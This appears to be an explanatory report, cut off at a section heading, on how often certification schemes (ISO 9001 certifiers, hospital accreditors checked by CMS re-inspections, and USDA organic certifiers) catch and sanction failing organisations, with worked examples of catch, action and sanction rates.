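# How often certification schemes catch and sanction failing organisations, and what that predicts for AI audits

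## What does a certificate promise, and who can take it away?

In certification, an outside body checks an organisation against a written standard and issues a certificate if the organisation meets it. Most farmers in the United States and the European Union need a certificate before they can sell a crop as organic. Factories hold certificates for quality management and software firms for information security, and in some industries suppliers need a particular certificate to bid for a contract. Most of the shoppers, purchasing departments and regulators who rely on certificates cannot inspect the farm or factory themselves.

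A certificate is informative only if organisations that fail the standard do not hold one. An auditor has to find the failure, and then somebody with the power to suspend or cancel the certificate has to do so. Only some schemes publish how often this happens. This now matters for AI companies too, because governments and customers have begun to ask for audits of them.

### The chain behind a certificate

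Certification starts with a standard, a document that lists requirements. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the best-known one, ISO 9001, which covers quality management. A company that follows it works out what its customers and the law require of its products, controls production accordingly, and corrects mistakes. ISO does not check compliance or issue certificates.

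Certifiers, most of them private companies, send auditors to an organisation and decide whether to grant it a certificate. They can later suspend the certificate until the organisation corrects a failure, or withdraw it permanently.

Many schemes also have a scheme owner, who writes the rules on who may audit, how often, and what follows a failure. For organic food in the United States this is the Department of Agriculture, which can itself move against a farm's certificate. For payment-card security it is a council that the card networks set up. ISO 9001 has no owner with that kind of power. ISO writes the standard, and it also writes rules for certifiers, but it has no control over them, as IAF and ISO's *Expected Outcomes for Accredited Certification to ISO 9001* makes plain. (The IAF, or International Accreditation Forum, was until this year the world association of accreditation bodies.)

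An accreditation body inspects certifiers, and there is usually one per country. Assessors at SADCAS (2023), which accredits certifiers in southern Africa, work through an 82-page checklist. Among other things, they check whether the certifier has hinted that certification would be quicker or cheaper for clients who hire a particular consultant. India's accreditation board, NABCB, has a similar form for certifiers of AI management systems, the *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026). On 1 January 2026 the IAF and its sister organisation for laboratories handed their work to a single body, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (IAF, *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations*, 2026). It runs a recognition arrangement among accreditation bodies, so a certificate issued under one member's supervision counts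 in another's territory.

An accreditation body can suspend or end a certifier's accreditation, but it does not normally cancel the certificates of individual companies. It also has no authority over unaccredited certifiers. Accreditation is voluntary, according to ISO's *How to become a certification body*, and ISO cautions that an unaccredited certifier is not necessarily disreputable. Buyers can look up certificates in CertSearch, a global database, but it lists only accredited certificates, according to ISO's *How to verify an accredited certification*.

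The organisation pays the certifier, and the certifier pays the accreditation body, but the buyer who relies on the result pays neither. *Conformity assessment* (Standards Malaysia, 2017), Malaysia's unchanged adoption of the international standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 17021-1, calls the client's fee "a potential threat to impartiality". To limit the threat, it bars certifiers from selling consultancy on management systems and says that an employee who has advised a client should not work on that client's audits for at least two years. It still allows certifiers to charge the organisations they audit, and whether this makes auditors more lenient is an empirical question.

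### Three years in the life of a certificate

Suppose a valve manufacturer wants an ISO 9001 certificate. It hires a certifier, which audits it in two stages. Stage 1 is largely a review of the company's documents and readiness. The auditors point out any weakness that could later count as a failure, and the company gets time to deal with it. At stage 2 they visit the plant to see whether the system on paper operates in practice. If they record a serious nonconformity (a failure to meet a requirement), the certifier must verify the correction before it grants the certificate. If it cannot do so within six months, it must repeat stage 2.

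Someone at the certifier who took no part in the audit decides whether to grant the certificate. Granting it starts a three-year cycle. Auditors return for a surveillance audit within twelve months of the decision, and again in the second year. These audits need not cover the whole system, but they always check the company's internal audits, its handling of complaints, and what it did about the failures recorded last time. In the third year, before the certificate expires, auditors carry out a recertification audit of the entire system, and a new cycle begins.

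If the valve maker still has an uncorrected major failure on the expiry date, the certifier cannot extend the certificate. The company then has six months to finish the outstanding work. If it misses that deadline, it must repeat at least stage 2.

Standards change during these cycles. A new edition of ISO 9001 was due on 16 September 2026, and NSF, an American certifier, expected certificate holders to have about three years to move to it (*ISO 9001:2026 published on September 16 2026*). The rulebook for certifiers, ISO/IEC 17021-1, has not changed; the Japanese Standards Association still listed the 2015 edition in July 2026 (*令和8年度第2回ISO上層委員会報告会*, 2026).

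### What the auditors see

Auditors interview some of the staff, watch some of the processes and read some of the records. At the closing meeting they must tell the company that sampling leaves uncertainty in the result. A clean report means that the auditors found no failure in what they looked at.

The certifier also agrees the visit dates with the company in advance and names the auditors, so that the company can object to any of them. A guide from the company normally accompanies each auditor on site. Certifiers can make short-notice or unannounced visits to follow up a complaint, a major change or a suspension, but these are exceptions. Between visits, the certifier relies largely on complaints and on the company, which must under its contract report any change that might affect its system.

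The certificate covers the management system rather than the products, so the valve maker may not print the certification mark on its valves or their packaging. IAF and ISO expected a certified company to consistently deliver products that meet customer and legal requirements, but conceded that the certificate doesn't guarantee that every product will conform or mean that the product is superior. Auditors also ask whether the system enables the company to meet its legal obligations, but ISO/IEC 17021-1 states that the audit "is not a legal compliance audit". According to the Japanese association, accreditation circles are now discussing whether to move into legal compliance audits. One worry is that entering such high-risk work carelessly would damage trust in existing certificates.

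### From nonconformity to withdrawal

Say the auditor at the first surveillance visit finds that the valve maker has missed the calibration date on two pressure gauges. The auditor records a nonconformity, citing the requirement and the evidence, and grades it. It is major if it affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results and otherwise minor, though several minor ones on the same point can add up to a major one. The auditor may not record it as an "opportunity for improvement" instead, or suggest how to fix it. The company has to analyse the cause itself and propose a corrective action by a deadline.

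The grade of a nonconformity affects both how the certifier checks the correction and who reviews the case. For a minor nonconformity, the certifier can accept the company's plan and confirm at a later visit that it worked. For a major one, it must verify the correction before granting or renewing a certificate. After a surveillance visit, the certifier may keep the certificate in force on the audit team leader's word, without a separate decision. The team leader must call in reviewers from outside the audit only for a major nonconformity or another matter that could lead to suspension. Separating auditors from decision-makers is the main internal safeguard against leniency, but at this stage it depends on the auditor first reporting a problem that serious. Certifiers also monitor their auditors' reports in general, though less strictly.

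TUV USA's *Suspension, Withdrawal and Changes on Certification* (2024) describes how one certifier suspends a client. The auditor recommends suspension in the audit report, with reasons, and emails the manager responsible for that client. The client manager files the request and selects a technical reviewer, who must not have worked on the audit. The reviewer decides, and a certification manager writes to the company with the reason, the actions it must take and a six-month deadline. An auditor who wants a client suspended therefore depends on the client manager to start the process.

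Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certifier "shall" suspend a certificate when the client's management system has "persistently or seriously" failed the requirements. DNV, one of the largest certifiers, has a slightly milder rule. Under its *Procedure for suspension and withdrawal of certificate*, it "may" begin a suspension when the system has "persistently and seriously" failed. The difference may be loose drafting, and neither version sets a numerical threshold for "seriously". DNV can also take gentler steps, such as removing the failing site or product line from the certificate's scope or warning the customer that it is considering suspension. In a grave case, it can withdraw the certificate at once without suspending it first.

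A certificate is invalid while it is suspended, and TUV USA tells suspended companies to remove every reference to it from their websites. If the company fixes the problem, the certifier must restore the certificate. If the company hasn't fixed it by the deadline, usually six months, the certifier withdraws the certificate or narrows its scope. The company can appeal against either decision, and DNV normally allows 21 days to do so. The certifier handles the appeal itself but must assign it to people who neither carried out the audit nor made the decision. A company that loses its appeal can still apply to a different certifier, since nothing in ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids it.

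Some suspensions have nothing to do with failing an audit. DNV and TUV USA both suspend clients for unpaid fees, and a client can ask for a suspension. If a client does not want its next audit, TUV USA gives it five days to confirm and then suspends the certificate. Many such cases are organisations voluntarily giving up their certificates or letting them lapse, but they are counted as punishments in any tally of lost certificates that omits the reasons. Outsiders can rarely tell the difference, because a certifier must tell anyone who asks whether a certificate is valid but must keep audit findings confidential unless the client consents or the law or a contract requires disclosure.

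### Certificates and attestations

Payment-card security uses a different kind of document, called an attestation. A large retailer that handles card data hires an assessor from a firm that the industry council has approved. The assessor examines the retailer's systems and signs a statement that the retailer met the card industry's security standard at the time of the assessment. The retailer gives the attestation to its bank, which answers to the card networks. SOC 2 reports, common among cloud-software companies, are similar. An accounting firm examines a company's controls over customer data and gives an opinion on them, either as of one date or over a period of months, and the company shows the report to its customers.

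An attestation describes the past. If a retailer switches off its firewall a week after the assessment, the assessor has no certificate to suspend and no duty to return before the next one. A certifier, by contrast, has to keep checking that a certificate is still true and withdraw it if it isn't. When an accountant records failures in a SOC 2 report, any penalty comes from the customers who read it. In the card industry, it comes from the banks and card networks, so the number of withdrawn attestations would reveal little about either system.

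### Are failures found, and are found failures punished?

The catch rate is the share of organisations failing the standard whose failure the audit records. The action rate is the share of organisations with a recorded failure whose certificate the certifier then suspends or withdraws. Enforcement statistics more often give the sanction rate, which is the share of all certified organisations whose certificate is suspended or withdrawn in a year.

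The sanction rate is easy to misread. Take a scheme with 1,000 certified organisations, of which 200 fail the standard. Auditors record the failure in 100 of them, a catch rate of 50%, and the certifiers suspend 10 of those, an action rate of 10%. The sanction rate is 1%. Now take a scheme of the same size in which only 10 organisations fail, and auditors catch and certifiers suspend every one. Its sanction rate is also 1%. In general, if suspensions follow only from real failures,

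sanction rate = share of organisations failing × catch rate × action rate,

and the same product can come from very different schemes.

The action rate also needs careful interpretation, because not every nonconformity is meant to lead to the loss of a certificate. Certifiers that suspend 5% of organisations with any recorded failure, even a gauge calibrated late, may be applying the rules exactly as written. If they suspend only 5% of organisations that leave major failures uncorrected past the deadline, they would be ignoring them. Both rates can be calculated from a certifier's own files, but the catch rate cannot, because it depends on failures that the auditors never recorded.

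## How can anyone tell how many failures are missed?

Certifiers in organic farming suspend or withdraw the certificates of about 14 in every 1,000 organisations a year. That sanction rate of 1.4% would fit a scheme in which 2% of organisations fail the standard and certifiers catch and punish 70% of them, or one in which 20% fail and certifiers catch and punish 7%. If the rate doubles, either more organisations are failing or auditors have become stricter. The certifiers' files cannot show which explanation is right in either case, because they leave out whatever the auditors missed.

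### Inspecting a second time

To find out how many failures auditors miss, someone has to inspect some of the organisations again. In a back-check, an independent inspector visits a random sample soon after the audit, without knowing what the first auditor found. Economists have used back-checks to test pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Suppose back-checkers visit 200 firms and find that 40 fail the standard. The first auditors had flagged 10 of those 40 and no other firms, so their catch rate is 25%. Of the 190 firms that passed the first audit, 30 are failing, or about 16%. A buyer choosing a supplier would care more about the 16%, because it is the chance that a firm with a clean report is failing.

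The back-check also provides the missing terms of the identity. If 20% of firms fail and auditors catch a quarter of them, auditors record failures at 5% of all firms. Since 1.4% of all firms are sanctioned, the action rate is 1.4/5, or 28%. If only 2% of firms failed, the back-checkers would have found about four failing firms instead of 40.

Four failing firms are too few to estimate a catch rate from. Even with 40, if auditors had caught 10 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would be roughly 14% to 40%. To find 40 failing firms in a scheme where 2% fail, back-checkers would have to visit about 2,000, and a lower failure rate would require more visits and cost more.

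Back-checkers miss failures too, but the estimated catch rate can still be right. If they miss half of all failures at random, they find 20 failing firms instead of 40. The first auditors will have flagged about five of those 20, which is still 25%, though the estimate of how many firms fail will be too low. If both inspectors miss the same failures, the catch rate will look higher than it is. For example, a firm that hides a second set of books from its auditor will also hide it from the back-checker.

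### Two inspections of the same hospital

The US government ran a large back-check programme on hospitals for decades. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, pays only hospitals that meet its health and safety conditions. A hospital can show that it meets them through a state agency's inspection or a private body's accreditation. "Accreditation" here means the hospital's certificate, and the private "accrediting organisations" that grant it act as certifiers. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, approves these certifiers, and the hospitals pay them.

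In the fiscal year ending September 2021, 82% of Medicare hospitals relied on accreditation, according to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025). One certifier, the Joint Commission, covered more than four-fifths of the accredited hospitals. DNV, which also certifies management systems, was a distant second. Certifiers inspect each hospital without warning at least once every three years.

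Congress has required checks on the Joint Commission's hospital inspections since 1972. Under the method CMS used until 2020, state inspectors fully reinspected a sample of hospitals within 60 days of the certifier's visit, without knowing its findings. CMS then compared only the serious failures in the two reports, meaning those that substantially limit a hospital's capacity to provide adequate care or that harm patients' health and safety. The certifier got credit for a serious failure if it had recorded a comparable finding of any grade. If it had missed even one serious failure, CMS counted the whole inspection as disparate.

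CMS published the result as a "disparity rate", the number of disparate inspections divided by the number of hospitals inspected twice. The denominator includes hospitals with nothing seriously wrong, so this rate is not the share of failing hospitals that certifiers missed. The table shows the catch rate for fiscal year 2019, the last full year of re-inspections, calculated from counts in the CMS report.

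| Type of facility | Inspected twice | Serious failure found by state | Missed by certifier | Disparity rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% | 13% |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 20 | 12 | 9 | 45% | 25% |
| Critical access hospitals (small, mostly rural) | 13 | 7 | 6 | 46% | 14% |
| Home health agencies | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% | 13% |
| Hospices | 32 | 6 | 6 | 19% | 0% |
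| Outpatient surgery centres | 67 | 26 | 23 | 34% | 12% |
| All | 315 | 107 | 93 | 30% | 13% |

The disparity rate for inspectors of home health agencies, which send nurses to patients' homes, was one-fifth of the rate for hospital inspectors, but both groups had the same catch rate of one in eight. The home health disparity rate was lower because few agencies had serious failures. CMS attributes this mainly to the lack of building requirements for care in people's homes.

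State inspectors re-inspected another 40 hospitals between October 2019 and early March 2020, when the pandemic stopped the programme. They found serious failures in 19, and the certifiers had matched their findings in one of those.

### Why the catch rate may be higher than 13%

Under CMS's disparity rate, a certifier could miss one serious failure at a hospital, record several others there, and still get no credit. The Joint Commission had recorded some of the same failures as the state at all five psychiatric hospitals that states re-inspected in fiscal year 2020, but CMS put its disparity rate at 100%. Certifiers do better when failures are counted individually. State inspectors recorded problems with sprinklers 165 times over the two years, and certifiers had comparable findings for 112 of them, or 68%. An inspector with a 68% chance of spotting any one failure will find every failure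 at a hospital that has five only about 15% of the time, if the chances are independent.

Fire safety and other building requirements were the largest source of missed failures, and CMS has complained about these misses for years. But certifiers did no better on the rest of the standard. In fiscal year 2019, state inspectors found serious failures outside the building requirements at 30 general hospitals, and certifiers had missed at least one such failure at 29 of them.

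The gap between the two visits matters more. CMS assumed that every failure the state found had already been there when the certifier came. Some of those failures must have arisen in between, which makes certifiers look worse than they were. The calculation also leaves out hospitals that fixed what the certifier caught before the state inspectors arrived. If a certifier catches 50 of 100 failing hospitals, and 40 of those 50 fix the problem before the state visits, the state finds 60 failing hospitals, of which the certifier had caught 10. The measured catch rate is then 17%, although the true one is 50%. The real catch rate could therefore be well above 13%.

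The disparity rate doesn't have this second weakness, because it never counts a hospital as a miss if the hospital repaired everything its certifier found and had no other failure. The 42% is therefore the more reliable figure, though failures that arose after the certifier's visit still inflate it. About two in five of the accredited hospitals in the sample had a serious failure that the certifier had not recorded at a visit within the previous 60 days.

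State and private inspectors may also disagree about what counts as a failure. CMS reduced this problem by accepting a finding of any grade as a match. But its disparity rate did not count failures that a certifier found and the state inspectors overlooked.

The sample was also small. The 99 hospitals were 3% of those with accreditation, and CMS picked them partly to suit certifiers' schedules and states' budgets. Even if CMS had chosen them at random, the 42% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had used the same kind of re-inspections to test the Joint Commission in *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals* (2004). The GAO asked CMS to estimate from the re-inspected sample how all of the Joint Commission's hospitals were performing.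 CMS never did, according to the GAO's record of the recommendation. It replied that the small sample was the fundamental problem and that it had no money to enlarge it.

Even without more precise figures, CMS has acknowledged that disparity rates for most types of facility have been above an acceptable level since fiscal year 2000. Yet it granted full approval, without conditions, in all 43 of its decisions on certifiers' renewal applications between 2011 and 2021. It scored certifiers' performance mostly on paperwork, such as whether their letters to hospitals contained the required information. In 2020 it retired five of these measures because certifiers consistently scored so well on them.

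### Watching instead of re-inspecting

CMS never resumed the re-inspections after the pandemic, so its latest report, released in September 2025, has no re-inspection results newer than March 2020. *Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts of Interest* (2026), a CMS rule issued in June 2026 that takes effect in June 2027, drops them permanently. Government observers will instead accompany the certifier's inspectors.

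Most commenters on the re-inspections wanted CMS to phase them out or abandon them. Hospitals disliked having two full inspections within 60 days, and commenters argued that comparing a hospital at two different times is a poor test of an inspector. The AHA, the hospitals' trade association, had also asked for direct observation of inspectors. CMS agreed that observation is less burdensome and gives a more accurate picture of how inspectors work.

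Observers check whether inspectors examine all the Medicare conditions they should. The new measure, the "process disparity rate", is the percentage the inspectors leave out. It averaged 10% in 11 pilot hospital inspections in 2018 and 2019, but CMS cautions against reading much into so few.

That 10% isn't comparable with the old 42%, because an inspector who examined every condition and overlooked a failure in each would have a process disparity rate of zero. CMS had also worried that certifiers would send their best teams to be observed, but it saw few repeat inspectors during the pilot and concluded that they had not. This leaves open whether ordinary inspectors are more careful when they know they are being watched.

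Observing inspections helps explain why inspectors miss problems. In the pilot, some certifiers' inspectors kept to a strict timetable even when a finding needed more investigation. Some worked through yes-or-no questions where state inspectors would have investigated further. Observers also found that inspectors may have accepted spoken assurances of compliance without checking them. CMS will make certifiers with poor scores publish a plan to improve, but the new system will not produce an estimate of how many failing hospitals pass.

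### How many hospitals lose accreditation

Hospital certifiers reported 21 denials of accreditation in fiscal year 2021, equal to 0.6% of the 3,509 accredited hospitals. The share of hospitals that lost a certificate they already held was probably lower, because the 21 denials may include new applicants, which a certifier must refuse if it finds a serious failure at the first inspection.

Denial rates varied widely between certifiers. DNV reported 13 denials in 167 inspections, and the Joint Commission four in 913. The difference may partly reflect which hospitals they inspected, since a quarter of DNV's inspections were of hospitals new to it, compared with 4% of the Joint Commission's. Re-inspections gave no sign that DNV was catching more failures. State inspectors found serious failures at nine DNV hospitals in fiscal years 2019 and 2020, and DNV had missed something at all nine. The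 Joint Commission had missed something at 47 out of 54. Nine hospitals are too few to rank the two certifiers.

CMS also suspects that the number of denials is too low. When it reviewed inspection reports, it found cases where the certifier's notes described a more serious failure than its grade indicated. The certifier had, in a sense, caught the failure, but the lower grade spared the hospital the consequences.

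When state inspectors find a serious failure, CMS stops treating accreditation as proof that the hospital meets Medicare's conditions and puts the hospital under state supervision until it complies. This works much like a suspension. If the hospital takes too long, CMS ends its participation in Medicare, which for most hospitals would mean losing a large part of their income. Some facilities that CMS had expelled from Medicare kept their accreditation, CMS (2026) reported in a memo on the new rule that will require certifiers to withdraw it.

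### What distorts the counts

In the year hospital certifiers reported 21 denials, 69 hospitals gave up their accreditation voluntarily. Across all types of facility, there were 904 voluntary withdrawals and 295 denials. The totals don't include the reasons for withdrawal. Some of the 69 hospitals may have closed or moved to another certifier, and others may have left because they expected to fail. If ten left because they expected to fail, counting them as failures would raise the rate from 0.6% to 0.9%. Early exits can also make a scheme look better in a back-check, because inspectors draw their sample from organisations that still hold a certificate.

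Suspensions for unpaid fees and missed audits, which the rules of DNV and TUV USA allow, inflate the count of sanctions for real failures. If seven of the 14 sanctions in the earlier example were for unpaid fees, the rate of sanctions for real failures would be 0.7%, and the action rate would fall from 28% to 14%.

Other failures come to light only after an accident or a complaint. In fiscal years 2019 to 2021, state inspectors following up complaints recorded 1,210 serious failures at accredited general and long-term hospitals. The most common concerned patients' rights (388), nursing (206) and infection control (144). Building faults, which certifiers missed most often in the re-inspections, were not among the five most common types, since patients and staff complain about what they see and few of them check equipment such as sprinklers.

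Complaint inspections cannot show what share of failures is caught, because inspectors go where they already expect trouble. During the pandemic, CMS told states to pursue only complaints that alleged immediate danger, and the number of complaint inspections at hospitals fell from 3,491 in fiscal year 2019 to 471 in 2020. Serious patients'-rights failures found at accredited general and long-term hospitals fell only from 137 to 117. Failures per inspection therefore rose several-fold, mainly because inspectors were visiting a different selection of hospitals, not because hospitals had become that much worse.

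## How many organic producers lose their certificate, and for what?

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) owns the American organic scheme and for several years published how many producers lost their certificates. It does not certify anyone itself. In 2022 it accredited 75 certifiers, some private companies and others state agriculture departments, which together certified about 46,000 farms, food processors and traders. USDA calls these "operations", and about 40% of them were outside the United States.

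A certifier reviews an operation's written organic plan and inspects the site every year. It must also make unannounced visits to at least 5% of its clients each year. If certifiers did only that minimum and picked clients at random, a farm could expect an unannounced visit about once in 20 years.

Carter, Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Appraising the administrative burden of USDA organic certification*, describe four ways a certifier can respond to a failure. It can verbally tell the producer to fix a small problem. It can send a notice of noncompliance, which also goes to USDA and requires the producer to submit a plan of correction. If the failure is major or the producer doesn't correct it, the certifier proposes suspension. If it finds evidence of a deliberate violation or falsified records, it proposes revocation, the scheme's term for withdrawing a certificate.

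### The yearly count

USDA counted 548 suspensions and 16 revocations in fiscal year 2018, which ended that September, and 595 suspensions and 14 revocations in fiscal 2019. The later annual reports cover calendar years and combine the two sanctions.

The table divides each total by the number of certified operations around the end of the period. Those numbers come from USDA's *Organic Oversight and Enforcement Update* (2019), its 2020 edition and the annual reports that followed.

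| Period | Certified operations | Suspended or withdrawn | Sanction rate | US operations only | Operations elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2018 | 43,004 | 564 | 1.3% | – | – |
| Fiscal 2019 | 44,896 | 609 | 1.4% | – | – |
| 2020 | 45,578 | 676 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| 2021 | 45,830 | 626 | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 2022 | 46,372 | about 980 | 2.1% | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| 2023–2025 | 47,566 (January 2025) | no total published | – | – | – |

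USDA gave the 2022 total only as "nearly 1,000", but also reported that the 452 American cases made up 46% of it, which implies about 980. The next annual report gave the number of certified operations at the start of 2023 as 43,583 instead of 46,372, which would make the 2022 rate 2.3%.

Revocation is very rare. In fiscal 2019 there were 14 revocations, one for every 3,200 operations and one for every 42 suspensions. Certifiers are supposed to propose revocation for deliberate violations, so they either found very few or dealt with them in other ways.

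Foreign operations lose their certificates more often than American ones, and in 2021 their rate was twice as high. This is hard to see in USDA's tables because they list counts by country, with the United States always at the top. USDA cautions that the counts don't imply a higher American rate.

The jump in 2022 has no obvious explanation. American cases rose from 273 to 452 and Peruvian ones from 20 to 95. USDA calls the total "one objective measure" of the impact of its own and certifiers' investigations, but a higher rate could equally mean that more operations were failing. Stricter enforcement is plausible, since the department's enforcement budget and staff had grown and its auditors had resumed visiting certifiers in person after two years of virtual audits, but this is a guess.

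USDA omitted the total from its report for 2023. As of August 2026, its list of enforcement reports included no annual report for any later year, and its quarterly figures ended with fiscal 2022.

### Surrenders and silent departures

Far more producers give up their certificates than lose them. The National Organic Coalition's *Why Are We Losing Organic Farms?* summarises an analysis of USDA's public database by Mallory Krieger, who works for a training service for organic agronomists. Between 2024 and 2025, 2,825 operations surrendered their certificates and 3,539 new ones joined. The surrenders come to about 10% of American operations a year, or roughly six for every American operation that had its certificate suspended or withdrawn in 2022, the last year with a count.

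Three certifiers gave Krieger the reasons their clients had offered for leaving certification. Between 40% and 50% had stopped farming organically but were still in agriculture, and 30% had gone out of business. The cost of certification was the reason for 8%, and the paperwork for 3%. The farming magazine Acres U.S.A., which covered the same webinar, reported that 20–25% gave no reason. Nobody appears to have cited an approaching sanction, but producers facing one have little reason to mention it.

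Some surrenders do follow enforcement. In 2020 several livestock sale barns gave up their certificates immediately after government investigators inspected them. In 2022 USDA concluded an investigation of 23 businesses in the Mexican blackberry supply chain and found that fruit from one region could not be traced to a specific certified farm. Nine certified businesses then left the organic market through surrender or suspension. USDA's *Settlement Agreements 2025* include one in which an Indian sugar cooperative agreed to surrender its certificate and drop its appeal. USDA's newsletter, *Organic Insider*, lists "a negotiated surrender" alongside suspension and revocation as a way of removing an operation from the market.

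If even one in 20 of the 2,825 surrenders was made to avoid a sanction, that would be about 140 operations, almost a third as many as the 452 that American certifiers and USDA sanctioned in 2022.

Counts of lost certificates also overstate how many operations failed, because an organic certificate doesn't expire. According to USDA's *Oversight Update*, an operation stays certified until it surrenders its certificate or someone suspends or revokes it. A farmer who quits and ignores the certifier's letters will therefore be suspended. Carter and colleagues found that 9% of the notices they examined concerned a failure to answer an earlier letter. Operators filed only 85 appeals in 2022, when about 980 operations lost their certificates, and many of those who didn't appeal may have had no further use for a certificate.

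A rule change can remove more operations than years of enforcement do. In January 2021 USDA ended an arrangement under which it accepted certifiers supervised by the Indian government. More than 4,000 Indian operations held certificates under it. By the July 2022 deadline, about 1,100 had moved to a certifier that USDA supervises directly. The other 2,900 or so outnumber all the operations suspended or withdrawn worldwide from 2020 to 2022, but USDA counted 43 sanctions in India for 2022.

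### What certifiers write producers up for

USDA's annual reports break the sanctions down by country but not by cause. The best evidence on causes comes from notices of noncompliance, which certifiers send one step before sanctions. Carter and colleagues used the Freedom of Information Act to request every notice sent to American operations from 2013 to 2015, and USDA finished delivering all 5,403 in March 2019. The researchers classified the failures in a random sample of 538 notices by the section of the regulations each one cited.

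Failures counted as administrative if they concerned certification procedures, fees or record-keeping, and as substantive if they concerned organic production itself, such as banned substances, crops, livestock, handling or labelling. Problems with the organic plan counted as both. Administrative failures appeared in 73% of the notices, substantive ones in 29% and problems with the plan in 13%. The shares add up to more than 100% because some notices cited several failures.

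The most common citation, in a third of the notices, was to the rules on continuing certification, which cover the yearly update and fee. Record-keeping was cited in 17%. Only 5% cited the section on allowed and prohibited substances, and 5% cited organic goods being mixed with non-organic ones or touching prohibited substances. Two of the 538 notices cited the pasture standard, which matters a great deal to people who buy organic milk.

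Most organic farmers may follow the production rules but be bad at paperwork, or certifiers may simply find what is easy to find. A certifier can spot a missing renewal form from the office, while a farmer who sprays a field in May may leave no trace by a September inspection. The notices fit both explanations equally well, because they record only what certifiers caught. Administrative and substantive violations are also hard to separate. Carter and colleagues point out that organic certification works by checking records, so some administrative requirements are necessary to verify the substantive ones. A farm with no purchase records could be careless or could be hiding purchases of non-organic feed.

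Later checks on pasture partly support both readings. In 2021 USDA sent certifiers seven notices for not verifying matters such as whether cattle had access to pasture throughout the grazing season (USDA, 2022). The next year its livestock specialists reviewed certifiers responsible for 52% of American cattle, sheep and other ruminant operations and found 16 deficiencies, including on pasture. So the near-absence of pasture citations may partly reflect certifiers who weren't checking properly. But government auditors also visited dairies, unannounced until the pandemic. In 2019 every dairy they targeted met the minimum of 120 days' grazing, with at least 30% of the cows' feed coming from pasture. These visits are the closest thing to a back-check in these records, but they covered one rule on one kind of farm, and the dairies knew the programme was under way.

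The notices also allow a rough estimate of the action rate. About 85% of the sample dated from 2015, which implies some 4,600 notices that year to about 27,000 American operations, or 17 for every 100. From 2020 to 2022, certifiers and USDA suspended or withdrew the certificates of 1.0% to 1.6% of American operations a year. If both figures were typical and each notice went to a different operation, 6% to 10% of operations with a recorded failure lost their certificates. The true rate would be higher if some operations received several notices, and lower if the records were incomplete, as the small numbers for 2013 and 2014 suggest. Most notices concern paperwork that a producer can correct quickly, so a rate this low isn't in itself evidence of leniency.

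USDA has published one set of figures that follows a single campaign from notice to sanction. In January 2023 it directed certifiers to look harder at businesses that handle organic livestock. Purdy (2025), then acting head of the programme, reported the results in *National Organic Standards Board Spring 2025 Meeting*. Certifiers had issued 134 notices of noncompliance, 15 proposals to suspend and one to revoke, and the outcome was one suspension, one revocation and two surrenders. The two sanctions equal 1.5% of the notices, or 3% with the surrenders included. Some of the other proposals may still have been awaiting a decision.

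### How frauds come to light

Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer, led a scheme that sold ordinary grain as organic. USDA (2021) put its value at $142 million. By December 2020 six people had pleaded guilty, and five of them had received prison sentences and had to forfeit millions of dollars. In November 2020 a South Dakota man admitted his part in a similar scheme worth about $75 million.

USDA presents the Missouri case as a success of its partnerships with other enforcement agencies. It doesn't credit a certifier's inspection or identify who first raised the alarm. The case shows that the sanction rate is a poor measure of the amount of fraud. An operation that falsely sold tens of millions of dollars' worth of grain as organic counts the same in the yearly total as a market gardener who never returned a form.

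In the other cases that USDA describes, the trigger was usually something other than the annual inspection:

- American organic sweet potatoes tested positive for prohibited substances, and a foreign government that had information on the exports shared it with USDA. Investigators traced the problem to a few certified packing firms in the south-east, some of which used prohibited chemicals on lines they shared with ordinary produce. At least one certifier had not been checking their precautions adequately.
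- A ship was already on its way from Turkey with 6,000 tonnes of soybeans labelled organic, worth $7.7 million, when someone raised concerns. The American buyer agreed to hold the cargo. Tests found genetically modified material at levels that accidental contamination could not explain, and the exporter is no longer certified.
- California's organic programme complained about raspberries from a certified Mexican trader that had tested positive for a prohibited substance. The grower had sprayed organic fields with equipment that it also used on non-organic onions and had not cleaned properly.

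USDA chose to publicise these cases, and it naturally prefers those in which its own staff played a part. If a certifier found at a routine inspection that a farm was selling more wheat than it could grow, and suspended the farm, the case would probably just add one to the yearly total. The examples show that annual inspections missed some serious failures, but not how many they caught.

Many cases begin with complaints. David Carter wrote for the Scholars Strategy Network in 2017 that the programme relied on citizens to identify fraudulent certifications. Complaints to USDA doubled from 374 in fiscal 2019 (Kloosterman, 2020, *Almost 600 organic certifications suspended in FY 2019*) to 755 in fiscal 2025 (Tucker, 2026, *National Organic Program (NOP) Update*). The department cut the average length of an investigation from 13 months in 2018 to under four in 2022.

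Most complaints, however, concern businesses that have no certificate to lose. *Organic Agriculture Standards* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) reports that 69% of the 327 cases open at the end of 2023 involved uncertified businesses making organic claims, and 12% involved suspected fraud. Of the 499 cases that USDA closed that year, 60% ended with the business complying voluntarily, for example by removing the word "organic" from its website, and 14% involved no violation. *USDA has received almost 1,000 complaints about operations selling organic products* (Chadde, 2024) found a similar pattern in case-level records that a data project had obtained. More than half of the investigations since 2019 had ended in compliance and only a few in civil penalties.

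USDA typically passes a complaint about a certified operation to that operation's own certifier to investigate. This is efficient, since the certifier knows the farm and holds its records, but the certifier may also have missed the problem earlier.

Fines vary a good deal from year to year. USDA levied $1.87 million in fiscal 2015, $30,750 in 2018, $804,300 in 2019 and more than $845,000 in 2025. Even the highest total is small compared with the sums in the grain cases, where criminal courts imposed the heavy penalties.

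### Appeals and settlements

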